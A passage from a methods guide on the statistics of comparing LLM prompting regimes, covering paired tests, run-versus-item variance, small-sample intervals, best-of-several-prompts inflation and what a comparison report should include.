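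An interaction also has several possible explanations. Demonstrations and reasoning might supply the same missing information about the label boundary, or fix the same unreadable replies. The interaction can also come from measuring accuracy in percentage points, since halving the errors adds 20 points to a score of 60% but only 5 to a score of 90%. Hebenstreit et al. (2024) ran into this problem with ten prompts and six models in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, where the larger models had little room to improve on the simple datasets.

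Detecting an interaction also takes more data than detecting a single contrast. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its variance is roughly twice as large if the cells are about equally noisy.

### Testing a difference on the same tweets

Suppose regime A gets 150 of the 200 tweets right and regime B gets 140. The two regimes' results on each tweet break down as follows.

| | B right | B wrong |
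|---|---|---|
| A right | 132 | 18 |
| A wrong | 8 | 42 |

The 174 tweets on which both are right or both are wrong say nothing about which regime is better. If the regimes were equally good, each of the other 26 tweets would be equally likely to favour A or B. McNemar's exact test computes how often 26 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 18 to 8:

p = 2 · Σ C(26, j) / 2²⁶, summed over j from 0 to 8, = 0.076

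A gap of 5 points or more would appear about one time in 13 if there were no real difference. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, uses this test to compare two models word by word.

Checking whether the two scores' 95% confidence intervals overlap is a common alternative, but it is the wrong test because the intervals don't reflect whether the regimes succeed on the same tweets. Here the intervals run from 69% to 81% for A and from 64% to 76% for B. The next table shows three cases with these same scores and intervals.

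| Only A right | Only B right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 18 | 8 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 40 | 0.34 |

Requiring that two intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the samples are independent. Hebenstreit et al. tested GPT-4 on 198 questions and scored it with Krippendorff's alpha against the correct answers. It scored 0.71 with a direct prompt (interval 0.64 to 0.79) and 0.83 with the best reasoning prompt (0.77 to 0.90). The intervals overlap, but an ordinary test of the difference, using their widths and ignoring pairing, gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, that reasoning prompt was the best of nine, and a standard correction for nine comparisons lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.006. A paired test might still meet that threshold, but we can't tell from the published intervals.

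Pairing can greatly reduce the number of items a comparison needs. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as McNemar's test across 40 pairs of models. For the 200 tweets above, the factor is about 3.

The choice of formula matters near the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The version of McNemar's test in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* is an approximation without a correction for small counts, and it would give a p-value of 0.0499 here. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses a rule of thumb: the exact test below 25 disagreements and a corrected approximation from 25 up. The corrected approximation would give 0.078 here, close to the exact result. A finding that is significant under only one of these formulas is weak.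 At the same rate of disagreement between regimes, the tester would need about 400 tweets for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference.

### Uncertainty from items and from runs

McNemar's test takes one result per tweet from each regime, so it suits voted labels. For single-run accuracy, the tester can average the five runs on each tweet, subtract one regime's average from the other's, and analyse the 200 differences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the variance of their mean:

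variance of the difference = (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here n is the number of items and K the number of runs per item. The first term, ω², measures how much the true difference between the regimes varies from item to item. The terms σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between runs on the same item, averaged over items. Adding runs shrinks only the second and third terms, while adding items shrinks all three.

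Miller's example assumes that each regime's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, and that the two regimes' chances have a 0.5 correlation. Then σ² is 1/6 for each regime and ω² is 1/12. Miller uses 1/9 for ω², apparently an arithmetic slip, so the published figures are slightly higher than those below. The table gives the smallest true difference, in points, that a test at the 0.05 level would detect 80% of the time.

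| Runs per item | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 2.6 |

One run on 1,000 tweets is as informative as unlimited runs on 200. Five runs on 200 tweets require as many replies as one run on 1,000, but can reveal only larger differences. Repeating runs makes sense when labelled tweets are scarce or when the tester also wants to measure agreement.

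Five runs on 200 tweets produce 1,000 replies, but it is a mistake to treat them as 1,000 independent results. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Pooling all the runs gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for estimating performance on those 99 problems alone.

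The right interval therefore depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work by the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. If the claim is about these 200 tweets alone, ω² drops out and enough runs can remove nearly all the uncertainty, but ω² stays if the claim is about sarcasm detection in similar tweets.

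Recent studies seem to disagree about how much repeated runs help. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited runs would narrow the interval for a typical model's score by only 14%, because about 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds much larger benefits. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models that each solve about half the problems must differ by about 11 points to reach the 0.05 significance level in an unpaired test with single runs. Either pairing or averaging over runs lowers the required difference to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

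The results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' 14% applies to one model's score, while Wang's largest gains apply to paired differences. Pairing cancels the item difficulty that both regimes share, so variation between runs makes up more of the remaining variance. In Zhou and colleagues' median case, the variance between runs is 0.34 times the variance between items. If two regimes had those variances and their chances of success on each item had a 0.9 correlation, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for their difference by about half. Zhou and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.3, whereas Wang finds that variation between runs tends to dominate at temperatures of 0.7 to 1.

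Many of the same tweets are probably hard for a model under both prompting regimes, so repetition should help more in this design than Zhou and colleagues' 14% suggests. A pilot with two or three runs would give estimates of both kinds of variance. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the publication behind NIST's summary, estimates them with mixed models, a type of regression that also estimates how hard each question is. These models can give narrower intervals but need more assumptions.

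### When the test set is small

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this approximation is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets all 20 questions right on a 20-question test, the normal approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval, which they recommend instead, runs from 84% to 100%.

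With 200 tweets and scores of 70% to 75%, this hardly affects the interval for a single score. It matters more for the paired comparison, which depends on only 26 disagreements. Miller's paired formula gives a p-value of 0.048, compared with 0.076 from the exact test. Bowyer and colleagues also offer a Bayesian interval for paired differences that performed well in their simulations, even with small samples.

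Macro-F1 needs separate treatment because it isn't an average over items. A random sample of 200 tweets from iSarcasmEval would contain only about 29 sarcastic ones, so the F1 score for that class would be very uncertain. A common way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap, which recalculates the score on many random resamples of the data. Bowyer and colleagues found that the bootstrap gave F1 intervals that were too narrow for small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian calculation from the counts of correct and incorrect labels in each class.

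Related items can also make the intervals too narrow. Several tweets from the same thread provide less information than the same number of unrelated tweets. Miller recommends grouping such items, which tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage.

### Reporting the best of several prompts

All these calculations assume that the tester fixed the prompts before seeing the test results. Reporting the best of several inflates the score, as with the sets of demonstrations described earlier. For m equally good wordings of regime A, the expected inflation is approximately

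inflation = c_m · SE · √(1 − ρ)

SE is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results across items, and c_m is the expected maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. If the true accuracy is 75% and the test uses 200 tweets, SE is 3.1 points.

| Prompts tried | c_m | Inflation if ρ = 0 | Inflation if ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
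| 5 | 1.16 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

The last column uses the correlation between regimes A and B in the paired example. If a tester tries ten prompts for A and only one for B, A should lead by an average of 2.7 points even if all eleven prompts are equally good, which is more than half of the 5-point difference in the example. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of leaderboards, notes that halving the number of tasks raises this bias by a factor of about √2.

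The choice of prompt can raise published scores without anyone intending it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compares published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, with the same models' scores under a range of plausible prompts. Most of the published scores were above the median for those prompts. The developers may have reported whichever prompt worked best during development.

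Choosing the prompt on one set of tweets and scoring it on another removes the bias, because luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measures inflation by subtracting a prompt's accuracy on 600 separate items from its score on the items used to select it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of governments, recommends three separate sets: 2 to 5 items for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. This split would leave only 40 to 60 of 200 tweets for the final test, too few to detect a 5-point difference reliably. A tester who used all 1,400 tweets in iSarcasmEval could tune the prompts on 400 and compare the regimes on the other 1,000.

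If labelled tweets are scarce, the tester can split them in many different ways, each time choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other. The average score then describes the method of choosing a prompt, not any single prompt, because different prompts may win on different splits. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) develops a method of this kind.

### What to report

Many published scores are recorded without basic test settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined a database of public results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 93.9% had no recorded temperature and 95.6% had no recorded token limit. Some of these settings may appear in papers that the database does not cover, but a reader who finds only the score can't repeat the test.

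For a comparison between prompting regimes, a report should state:

- the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the runs
- the full prompt for every cell, including separators, label definitions and the answer format
- the source, number, order and labels of the demonstrations, and how often the tester redrew them
- whether built-in reasoning was on, at what effort, and how many tokens the replies used
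- the temperature, other sampling settings and token limit, including any that the provider doesn't let users control
- the parser's code, the number of parse failures and refusals in each cell, and how the tester scored them
- the source of the test items, the number in each class, any grouping among them, and any check for leaks into training data
- the number of runs per item, the voting and tie-breaking rules, and the cost of each regime
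- single-run accuracy, voted accuracy and agreement for every cell, with counts of correct and incorrect labels by class
- the main contrasts chosen in advance, with paired differences, their intervals and the test used
- whether the intervals apply to these items only or to similar items as well
- every prompt tried, and which items the tester used to choose between them
- the reply and parsed label for every item and run, so that others can check the parser and recalculate the results
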